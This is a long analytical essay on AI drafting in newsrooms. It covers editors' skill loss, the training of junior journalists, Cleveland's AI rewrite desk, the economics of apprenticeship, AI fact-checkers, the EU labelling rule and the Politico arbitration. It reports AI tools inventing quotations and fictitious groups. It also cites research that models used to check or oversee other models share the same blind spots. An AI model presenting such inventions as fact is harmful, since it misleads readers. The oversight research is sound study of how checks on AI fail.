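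Checking drafts also does less to maintain an editor's skill when the drafts contain few errors. An editor who opens every source but finds a mistake only twice a year will stay good at searching transcripts, but may forget what a subtle distortion looks like. The risk is probably greatest at outlets where nearly every draft comes from an accurate AI and the editor no longer does reporting. Such an editor would get little practice in three of the four skills, and would keep the fourth only by still opening sources that almost always confirm the draft.

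## New editors: whether the skill is still learned, and who pays

Even an editor who never loses any skill eventually retires, and the newsroom then needs a replacement who has learned the job. Journalists have mostly learned it at work. Beginners wrote routine stories, which a senior editor corrected, and those who improved got harder stories and in time edited other people's work.

The routine work was tedious but taught a good deal. In *Journalism will rebuild the apprenticeship ladder*, Lowe (2026) remembers searching old clippings and records before every interview, and credits that work with teaching her to spot inaccuracies and contradictions. An editor's corrections could also have a lasting effect. A columnist in Nieman Reports (2023) once misspelled several words, including the name of former Chicago mayor Jane Byrne. Her editor handed her a typed spelling quiz and told her she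 would never be a great journalist without attention to detail. Many years later, she still checked Byrne's name twice before filing the column.

The same column describes a memorial for Mike Pride, who edited the *Concord Monitor* in New Hampshire for 25 years. Felice Belman, who worked there and is now an editor at the *New York Times*, reminded the mourners how, as beginners, they had botched quotations and miscalculated the local tax rate. Copy editors look for the same mistakes in other people's stories. But these are fond memories from people who did well, and reporters who learned nothing from their editors probably didn't speak.

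AI drafting mainly removes the first step in learning: if software writes the routine story, the beginner makes fewer mistakes, and the senior editor spends more time correcting the AI's. A beginner can still learn from those corrections, as the student journalists using ReelFramer did, but someone has to make them. The *Nieman Reports* column blamed hedge-fund owners, not AI, for the loss of the mid-level editors who used to do this. Lowe expects that fewer people will have time to coach young journalists just as newsrooms begin to expect more of them.

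### The Cleveland rewrite desk

The *Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, Ohio, has gone further than most newspapers in separating reporting from writing. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired a journalist to run an AI "rewrite desk". According to the Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer* (2026), a reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the rewrite editor, who prompts an AI tool to turn them into a draft. The rewrite editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check. The paper uses the desk mostly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties.

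The desk became famous after Quinn wrote in February that a recent graduate had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship on learning that it involved no writing. He blamed journalism schools for turning students against AI, and argued that relieving reporters of writing had given each of them an extra workday a week.

Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, made the same case in CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). She said reporters were producing as many stories as before and had gained a day for field reporting. One of them, Hannah Drown, spent some of that time in Lorain County, listening to farmers worried about a land deal. The *Washington Post* reported that the county reporters must now file four stories a day, which leaves two hours for each in an eight-hour day. Both accounts can be true only if these reporters were already filing about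 four a day, or if Atassi was describing the whole newsroom.

Atassi acknowledged that the AI makes things up, most often quotations, but said that no such error had been published. The desk was about six weeks old at the time. Her claim covers only errors that someone noticed, so it excludes any invented quotation that got past both the reporter and the editor. Still, the arrangement is better than most at catching false quotations, because the reporter who checks the draft also did the interview.

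Four current and former staff members told the *Washington Post* anonymously that the growing use of AI had harmed quality and morale. One said it deprived younger journalists of on-the-job training. They probably do lose training in writing, but less so in checking. A reporter who compares every AI draft with their own notes practises tracing claims to their source, which is the skill that matters most for catching a language model's inventions. Drown also says she still outlines the story and decides what the news is.

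But Drown already knew how to write a news story, and a new graduate may not. Reporters also find out what they don't know by writing. A reporter writing that a county may lose 41 sheriff's cars to repossession might realise that they never asked who holds the loan. If an AI writes a smooth paragraph around the gap, the reporter may never notice it.

Newspapers have separated reporting from writing before. Reporters used to telephone their notes to colleagues on rewrite desks, who wrote the stories. Because those colleagues were people, the newsroom was still training writers. Quinn has suggested giving the AI rewrite job to new graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. Seeing many drafts would be good practice, but they would be judging quotations from interviews they had not heard. The job could work as a training post if a senior editor went through their decisions with them.

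The alternative to the fellowship in Cleveland may also have been no job at all. A fellowship without writing teaches less than a traditional reporting job, but more than no job. Quinn said the newsroom had shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and the paper had closed most of its suburban bureaus more than a decade earlier. Poynter reported that when Quinn was later asked about the paper's AI-made videos, he said it lacked the resources to make them any other way.

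### Programmers learning with AI

Nobody seems to have tested whether journalists who begin with AI drafts become worse editors. The closest experiment comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find mistakes in code that used it.

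The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes, which are the part of the quiz most like editing, and narrowest on questions about reading code.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because more went wrong for them. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the cause themselves. Recordings of their screens also showed that people used the AI in very different ways:

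| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

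Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI scored roughly 66%. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those without AI, in about the same time. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be keener or better programmers to begin with, so requiring everyone to ask for explanations might help less than the table suggests.

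The experiment lasted about an hour. Participants received a flat fee and had no further use for the library, and they might have tried harder to learn something their job required. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were learning a new tool rather than a profession. Newer AI agents, however, need even less human involvement than the 2025-style chat assistant in the study, so beginners who use them could learn less. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and would presumably have preferred a different result.

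The role of errors is probably what carries over best to editing. But a programmer's mistake often produces an error message, whereas a reporter can write a false sentence and see nothing wrong. The columnist in *Nieman Reports* learned of mistakes from an editor who gave a spelling quiz. If editors learn from this kind of correction, a beginner who works with AI under a demanding editor may learn more than one who writes every word alone and is never told what was wrong.

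AI may also reduce contact with senior colleagues. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 junior developers said they no longer asked seniors how to do things, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and system design. This gives seniors more time, which they could spend on harder questions. But seniors also learn from simple questions what a junior has misunderstood. If a trainee always asks a chatbot, an editor might never discover that the trainee can't tell a percentage from a percentage point.

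The experiments support a limited concern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they repeatedly find AI improves people's immediate results, while their unaided ability stays flat or falls depending on how they use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody measures what people learn at work across whole industries.

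### Why publishers pay too little for training

A publisher that stops hiring beginners saves their salaries immediately. It may not miss the editors they would have become until five or ten years later, when those editors might have been working for someone else.

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms underinvest in skills that workers can take elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is finished. Much of copy-editing is portable, since an editor who can spot a wrong percentage at one publication can do it at another. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that employers got around this by having juniors do useful routine work for low pay while they learned. A law firm, for example, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. If AI does the routine work, the junior has much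 less to offer in return for the training.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten publishers each decide whether to train one junior. AI writes the routine stories, so in the first period a junior costs $30,000 more than their work brings in. By the second period, each trained junior is an editor worth $60,000 more to an employer than their wages. These editors spread evenly across the ten publishers, regardless of who trained them.

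| Choice | Gain to publisher A | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All ten train a junior | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Only publisher A cuts its junior | $54,000 | $24,000 |
| All ten cut their juniors | $0 | $0 |

Publisher A gains $24,000 by cutting its junior, because it can still hire its share of the editors that the other nine have trained. Each of the others can make the same calculation. If all ten cut their juniors, each ends up $30,000 worse off than if all had trained one. No publisher can fix this alone, because one that trained a junior while the others did not would pay $30,000 and could expect only a tenth of the resulting editor's value, or $6,000.

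Before AI, the junior's stories might have covered the whole $30,000. Each publisher would then have gained $60,000 if all ten trained and only $54,000 if it alone cut its junior, so it would have had no reason to cut. In this example, AI makes training editors more expensive without making trained editors any less valuable.

The result depends on how many trainees leave. If half stayed with the publisher that trained them and the others spread out evenly, each publisher would get back $33,000 for every $30,000 it spent on training, so every publisher would have reason to train editors. Knowledge of a beat makes trainees less likely to leave, because a reporter's contacts in Lorain County are worth little to a paper in another state. The example also leaves out what errors cost readers and the people in the news. When the *Idaho Statesman* wrongly listed a brewery as closing, the brewery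 lost sales. A publisher that counts only its own costs would undervalue a good editor even if that editor never left.

### Two models of AI and apprenticeship

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when employers still profit from training juniors. In their model, juniors have no money to buy training and cannot credibly promise to pay for it later, so they work in exchange for it. AI takes over simple tasks, which raises the skill level a junior must reach before being useful at all. But it can also make fully trained people more productive, which raises the value of finishing the training.

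Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. For example, if such a novice produced $40,000 of work a year, a trained editor would have to produce about $109,000. Below that ratio, senior staff have less knowledge to sell to juniors, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the career path unprofitable.

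No newsroom seems to have measured this ratio. An editor who can reliably supervise hundreds of AI drafts might be very productive, which would favour training. But the model includes only output that an employer can sell, and a publisher rarely earns more because an editor caught an error before publication. A publisher could therefore find the ratio too low to justify training, even where a good editor is worth a great deal to the public. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the two effects as a race and does not predict which will win.

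*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that training can suffer even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In this model, beginners learn by working beside an expert and become about as good as that expert. If the best newspapers automate their routine work and hire fewer beginners, the beginners they would have hired find jobs at weaker papers. Just as many people enter the profession, but fewer of them learn from its best editors, so they later pass on less to their own juniors. Beginners would pay for a place at a better paper, but they have little money and their wages cannot fall below zero.

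In Ide's model, automation raises output at first, and the later loss isn't inevitable. If AI reduces the time an expert needs to supervise each project, the expert can take on more projects and more beginners. At the *Plain Dealer*, this would mean Quinn using the hours saved on writing to hire and coach more fellows. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the less hopeful case better, but it comes from hiring figures, which do not record whom beginners learn from.

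Governments or employers can change the incentives. Garicano notes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certained training. In the example with ten publishers, a subsidy covering 90% of the $30,000 would leave each publisher paying $3,000 for an expected return of $6,000, so all of them would train editors. Publishers could also share the cost of a joint programme, or require trainees to accept lower pay for some years after training. Lower pay would be hard on people entering a shrinking, poorly paid profession.

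### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

The best-known evidence on entry-level hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

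Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work, but the researchers warn that they have not shown that AI caused it.

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much AI has to do with young people's difficulty finding work. Some blame higher interest rates, which discourage hiring generally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Accounting for interest rates did not change the figure, but accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut it to 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and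 remote work cut it to 8, which is not statistically significant.

Employers may have become less keen on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting graduates most because it does the kind of work they learn at university. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, but by November 2022 the more exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap that has opened since is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. This uncertainty applies fully to journalism, which mostly recruits graduates.

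Comparable figures for newsrooms do not seem to exist. The *Plain Dealer*'s fall from 400 people to 71 covers all ages, and much of it must have happened before language models. In The Objective's *It’s healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026), an early-career journalist writes that most of the reporting jobs they come across ask for knowledge of AI, and that some are for an "AI-assisted reporter". This is one person's impression, and it suggests more strongly that the jobs are changing than that they have disappeared.

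In Australian digital advertising, a related trade, entry-level roles made up 1% of vacancies in 2026, and half of all vacancies required at least six years' experience, according to AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (2026). But only 40% of the companies were hiring, and an executive at the advertising group Publicis replied that its hiring of coordinators had tripled in a year.

For a while, an employer can hire people trained elsewhere instead of training its own. In April, Fortune (2026) described technology companies filling junior posts with experienced workers at beginners' pay. Publishers can do the same as long as layoffs like McClatchy's keep leaving trained journalists looking for work. A shortage of editors would therefore appear late, probably after the publishers that caused it had stopped thinking about training.

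### Whether AI can teach editors, or change what they need to know

A beginner with AI has help that earlier beginners lacked. When the education reporter has gone home, or the job has been cut, a chatbot can explain how a school budget works and suggest what to ask about it. Lowe also thinks AI can free beginners for deeper reporting. They might take on difficult stories in their first year instead of their third, and learn faster.

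*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible. About 37% described doing work they could not have done before, and developers said they had learned new skills. However, the survey did not test those skills, and people can complete a task with AI without being able to do it alone. It also found that AI's ability to supply skills had outpaced its ability to judge its own work reliably, so developers still had to provide the judgement.

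Some of the old training may not be worth preserving. Software can check the spelling of Jane Byrne's name, and future editors may have little need to spell well. Garicano draws the line at what he calls the supervision threshold, above which people can direct AI and recognise when it states something plausible but false. People below it can do only what AI already does. An editor above the threshold might write fairly slowly but know which claims a model tends to exaggerate and where to check them.

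This is a better answer to the complaint about writing than to the one about judgement. The columnist's editor told her that the quiz was about more than spelling, and the editor was probably right. Beginners may get into the habit of checking details by getting small ones wrong, and it is unclear whether someone who never does the small tasks would pick up the habit on larger ones. Garicano proposes that universities bring students closer to the threshold before anyone hires them. That would move the cost from publishers to students and taxpayers, and it would depend on journalism schools teaching the skills that Quinn accuses them of neglecting.

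Future models may also need less supervision. A reporter who starts in 2026 might become a senior editor in the mid-2030s, when AI drafts could contain so few errors that a newsroom would hardly miss the editors it didn't train. Given how fast models have improved, a publisher could reasonably expect this. But the skill needed to catch errors may instead keep rising, until only a very good editor would notice those that remain. A publisher that had stopped training would then need years to produce such an editor, and its rivals would have none to spare.

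## Replacing the lost checks: AI checkers, practice and rules

The last premise of the argument against replacing editors is that nothing else makes up for the human checking a newsroom loses. This was false at AP, where people checked the data and the templates instead of each story. Language models have no templates to check, so some newsrooms use a second model to check the first.

### Checks by the person who did the work

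At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks every suggestion before a journalist checks it, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner.

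The second model may have rejected some good headlines and passed some bad ones, so its rejection rate doesn't measure what share of the bad headlines it caught. Schibsted, which owns VG, could estimate that share by having editors judge samples of both the rejected and the passed headlines.

*Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily that Schibsted also owns, lets AI write only a short version of each finished story, not the story itself. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. The editor's check adds a minute or two. About one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. With 20 stories a day, reporters would save between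 20 minutes and an hour and a half in total.

These are one editor's estimates, and the one-in-ten figure counts only faults that somebody noticed. Trattner discloses that Schibsted and *Bergens Tidende* help fund his research centre.

The check is quick because the reporter already knows what the summary should say. Trattner contrasts this with a survey of 1,150 American employees, who reported needing nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Office documents are longer than news summaries, and the person checking them often didn't do the original work, so they must first find the right answer.

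The time saved in Bergen therefore depends on reporters still doing the reporting. If AI wrote the full story from documents, nobody at the paper would know the material, and checking even the summary would mean reading what the AI had read. Reporters who know the material can still miss errors, as the *Sacramento Bee*'s did in a story they had covered themselves. At *Bergens Tidende*, an editor also reads the summary, coming to it more as a reader would.

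### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors miss only 4% between them, because the second catches 80% of the 20% that got past the first. If both miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing and they miss 20%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

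share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for AI judges, models that pick the better of two answers. The last column below applies the paper's correlations to two checkers that each catch 80% of errors.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
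| A leading model and a small, freely available one | 0.07 | about 5% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | about 11% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on average | 0.56 | about 13% |
| Identical | 1 | 20% |

GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93%. Using a second model from another company did not help much, because Google's Gemini models were about as correlated with each other (0.40) as leading models from different companies. The small models made more independent errors, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

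Older research found similar results. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The first also found especially similar mistakes among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of AI judge.

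Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If three of every 100 official answers were wrong, three good judges would all appear to get those questions wrong. Choosing between two answers also differs from searching a long text, where a checker can overlook something.

Combining models helped much more in a search of that kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. An error counted as caught if any one system flagged it, whereas Hossain's judges decided by vote. Pooling warnings also pools false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

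All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. AP's Under Armour story also left out the restructuring, and some of the Norwegian summaries leave out the main point. A reporter who knows the story is well placed to notice what is missing.

For a newsroom, the second checker's access to source material probably matters more than which company made it. Two models that have only the draft could both rate the invented Poilievre remark as plausible, but a single model that also has the text of the speech can detect that the remark isn't in it.

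### How many errors AI checkers find

Three recent tests give an idea of how well models find factual errors that researchers have planted:

| Test | Best checker | Planted errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research papers | GPT-5 | 60% | 83% |
| Japanese news articles | GPT-5.4 | 39% | 79% |
| Psychology papers | Best of several systems | 71% | Not measured |

The first row comes from *To Err Is Human*, in which Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in copies of five papers. They measured the accuracy of the checker's warnings separately, on 60 published papers. The checker did better on formulas (67%) than on ordinary text (56%), which is most of what an editor reads.

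The Japanese test is the closest to newspaper work. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections published by the business newspaper Nikkei into types, then planted similar errors in other articles. Without access to search or other sources, GPT-5.4 did well when a wrong unit or a missing zero made a figure absurd, and much worse when finding the error required knowledge of a particular fact.

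They also tried the model on 147 of the real errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, fell from 52% to 17%. But all of these errors had reached print, so the newspaper's own checks had missed them. Any the model found would have been an improvement, as long as an editor had time to sort out the false alarms.

Giving an AI checker the right sources helps. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models did badly even with web search, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence. Each model had to match PolitiFact's choice among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so it could recognise a false claim and still be marked wrong.

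Models have become much better at finding facts about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 test, the best four chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of questions about that day's BBC stories. The best systems scored about 60% on a comparable test in 2022. However, a checker must first decide which sentence to doubt, which the chatbots didn't have to do because each question identified the fact they needed to find.

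Nobody seems to have tested human editors and AI checkers on the same drafts with the same planted errors. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty draft replies to patients did worse than GPT-5 on research papers, but the errors and texts were too different for a fair comparison.

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out AI reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49% thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would have caught, while 14% disagreed. Respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor problems, which would waste the time of an editor on deadline.

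### The case for letting machines check

Errors in print harm readers, whoever was supposed to catch them. Fast Company Middle East judges the choice between an AI fact-checker and a person by how many errors each removes. On this view, people's ability to catch errors matters only as long as they are better at it than AI, and there are good reasons to expect AI to do better.

An AI checker can compare every draft with its source without being distracted by deadlines or other work. A newsroom can test the checker overnight on thousands of deliberately planted errors, which is more testing than any editor would accept. It can also install a better checker the day one is released, whereas training a new editor takes years.

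AI also finds errors that many people have missed. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in each day's featured article for a month in late 2025. Volunteers review these articles for accuracy before they appear on Wikipedia's main page. Bayer, an experienced Wikipedia editor, judged that ChatGPT had found a real error in 28 of the 31 articles. One error was a wrong floor count for a New York skyscraper, which a vandal had apparently inserted in 2020.

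Even a mediocre checker can save editors a lot of time. Suppose a newsroom publishes 200 stories a day, ten of which contain an error. Its AI checker finds six of the ten, in line with Bianchi's result, and raises one false alarm for every ten stories. (Bianchi's checker raised almost one per paper, but research papers are much longer.) Editors then have 26 warnings to check, which takes a little over two hours at five minutes each. In the same time, an editor could compare about nine randomly chosen stories with their sources, at 15 minutes each. Those nine would contain about half an error on average, so even a perfect editor would usually find none.

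The argument for AI checkers is already very strong for claims that an accessible document can settle, and better models will make it stronger. A publisher that protected editors' jobs by refusing to use an AI checker would publish errors it could easily have removed.

But editors are still needed, because someone has to recognise that only six of the 26 warnings are right. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia, still often spent considerable time learning about a subject before he could judge a warning. For instance, ChatGPT wrongly flagged a video game's sales figure as unsupported by its source, and it measured an archaeological site's distance from the sea from the wrong point on the coast. An AI checker can take over much of the reading and spotting of possible errors, but an editor still needs the knowledge to judge its warnings and the authority to change the story.

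Some facts are also unavailable to a model. WIRED's *AI Just Isn't Right*, written by a fact-checker, argues that very little of what people know is on the internet, and describes phoning people to find out the rest. An AI checker can compare a quotation from an interview with a recording, but if it has no recording, somebody has to call the person quoted.

The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes an experimental tool that gave each statement in an article a confidence score and sent the doubtful ones to fact-checkers. This makes good use of their time, but a plausible false statement could get a high score and never reach them. Skitka's students often missed events that their aid failed to announce. Editors would therefore do better to read an important story before they see the tool's warnings, so that a lack of warnings can't reassure them.

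### Keeping editors in practice

If newsrooms still need editors to judge warnings and find omissions, they need ways to keep editors practising those skills. There is little evidence from newsrooms on how to do this, so most of the evidence has to come from other occupations.

Seeded errors can keep editors alert as well as measure their performance. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners whether they spotted them. One seeded error a day would give an editor a reason to keep looking even when real errors turn up only every few weeks. In the visual search experiments, brief bursts of frequent targets had this effect but also led to more false alarms.

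Measuring an editor's catch rate reliably takes many seeded errors. If an editor catches 16 of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%. A newsroom could collect 100 results across its whole desk in a few months, but judging one editor on a month of results would be unfair. Editors should also seed omissions by deleting important facts, as Litvak did, because AI checkers seem most likely to miss those. The publishing software has to block any draft that still contains a seeded error, or the test will mislead readers.

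Editing some stories without AI is meant to preserve editors' skill. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy studies, which conflict. Doctors in both Japan and Poland kept doing some examinations unaided, but only the Polish doctors found fewer growths. Neither study shows how much unaided practice is enough. *Bergens Tidende* avoids much of the problem because its reporters write every story themselves. A newsroom that drafts with AI could set aside one story in ten to edit without AI, chosen at random so that editors don't keep only the easy ones.

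The case for reading the source before the draft rests more on reasoning than on evidence. An editor who has just read the council's report has some idea of what a summary should contain, so they may notice what it leaves out. Casner's team made a similar suggestion for pilots. But telling people to do this probably won't be enough, since telling Skitka's students to check every instruction made no reliable difference. The software could instead hide the summary until the editor has opened the source and typed in its main point. If that took three minutes per summary, it would add an hour and a half to a day of 30 summaries, so a newsroom might reserve it for stories where a mistake could do real harm.

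Limits on stories per editor have the clearest support, because the software reviewers whose workload doubled approved the extra changes without comment. The Indian news site Scroll already has such a limit, and other newsrooms can easily calculate their own. An editor who has five hours a day for checking and needs 15 minutes to compare a story with its sources can check 20 stories. If a newsroom with one such editor produces 60 stories a day, it can hire two more editors, publish fewer stories, or publish 40 without a proper check.

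### Europe's labelling rule

Publishing those 40 stories has a legal consequence in the European Union. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a recent amendment postponed some duties on the technical marking of AI output to December 2, but not the labeling of news stories.

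In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) set a fairly high standard for the exemption. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement and deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the review must include fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy don't count. A publisher loses the exemption if it uses AI to make substantive changes after an editor has approved a story. An AI summary of a reporter's article needs its own review, even if an editor has already approved the article.

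In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then does a superficial grammar check. Those articles still need a label.

The rule is a weaker safeguard than this standard suggests. A publisher can label its stories and have nobody check them. If it instead claims the exemption, outsiders can't easily tell whether an editor spent 15 minutes or 15 seconds on a story. The guidelines also let media companies rely on existing editorial processes, which may have been designed for far fewer stories. It is unclear whether a reporter's check of a few seconds would count, even if the reporter wrote the original and the check works well.

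The exemption also depends on human involvement, not accuracy. A publisher with an excellent AI checker and no editors would have to label its stories, while one whose editors read every story but miss half the errors would not. If machines become better checkers than people, the label will be a poor guide to accuracy. Readers could still use it to see whether a person had judged a story fit to publish, which some may care about for its own sake.

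The British press regulator Impress has a stricter rule for the publishers it regulates. Impress' *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the regulator's code requires human review of every use of AI that leads to published journalism, so publishers cannot label AI content instead of reviewing it.

### The arbitration at Politico

Journalists can also bargain for human checks, as they did at McClatchy and at the American political news company Politico. Politico's 2024 union contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. The union took the company to arbitration over two tools and won in November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*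 (2025).

The first tool posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's homepage. No one edited them, and they contained factual errors that the company did not correct. The second tool wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers, citing Politico's journalists, also without editorial review. The union said this tool had described the lobbying aims of nonexistent groups such as the "Basket Weavers Guild" and reported that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling overturned in 2022, was still law. According to TokenRing (2025), Politico argued that the newsroom's contract did not apply to this tool because the company's engineers had built it. The arbitrator rejected this argument.

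A beginner on Politico's politics desk could have caught the mistake about *Roe v. Wade*, but the company had not involved the desk. Politico still had editors who could catch such errors, and the contract gave them a claim to authority over text that another department produced. The *Washington Post*'s journalists seem to have had no such claim over its podcasts.

The arbitrator wrote that AI as used in these cases "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output." That judgement covered two tools from 2024 and 2025 whose output was not edited, and the arbitrator was deciding whether Politico had broken its contract, not measuring error rates. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how accurate a current model with a good checker would be.

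In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union had filed its first grievances 21 months earlier. A contract can stop a publisher from running a tool without human checks, but too slowly to keep a particular error from readers. It also protects only newsrooms whose union is strong enough to win such terms.

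### Reviewers who only take the blame

A rule that requires human review can also leave the reviewer worse off. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, Stenbom Swedling argues that oversight does not scale as AI systems become more complex, and that past some point the person in the loop has no real control. The journalist then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not have prevented, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Stenbom Swedling makes this criticism as the founder of a lab at Schibsted, a company that relies on human review.

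The editor with 60 stories and five hours is in this position, because they must approve all 60 but can properly check only 20. If the errors are spread evenly, two-thirds of them will be in stories the editor had no time to check. The publisher can still say that a person reviewed everything and blame that person for the mistakes, so it has less reason to reduce the workload or fix the tool. A nominal review may therefore be worse than none. If unreviewed stories were labelled, readers would at least know that nobody had checked them.

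The objection is weaker where the journalist had a real choice. The *New York Times* reporter who used an AI summary as a quotation could have checked the speech, and it was reasonable to expect that. If nobody held editors responsible at all, they might check less carefully. Skitka's students made more errors when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

Stenbom Swedling proposes changing the journalist's job instead. She imagines two ways to cover company earnings with AI agents. In one, the agents write and publish everything, and journalists are there mainly to be liable. In the other, the agents write basic reports and flag unusual patterns, while journalists interview people and work out what the results mean. A journalist covering Under Armour in the second way would have a reason to read about the restructuring, and would know the material when checking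 the AI's report.

Where editors still review stories, publishers can match their responsibility to what they were able to check. The Commission's guidelines allow the publishing company to hold legal responsibility, so the law does not require an individual editor to hold it. A publisher could record how many stories each editor had to approve that day and which sources they opened. If an editor was assigned 60 stories and an error appears in one of the first 20, it is fair to ask the editor what went wrong, but if the error appears in the 50th, the publisher should ask whoever assigned that many.
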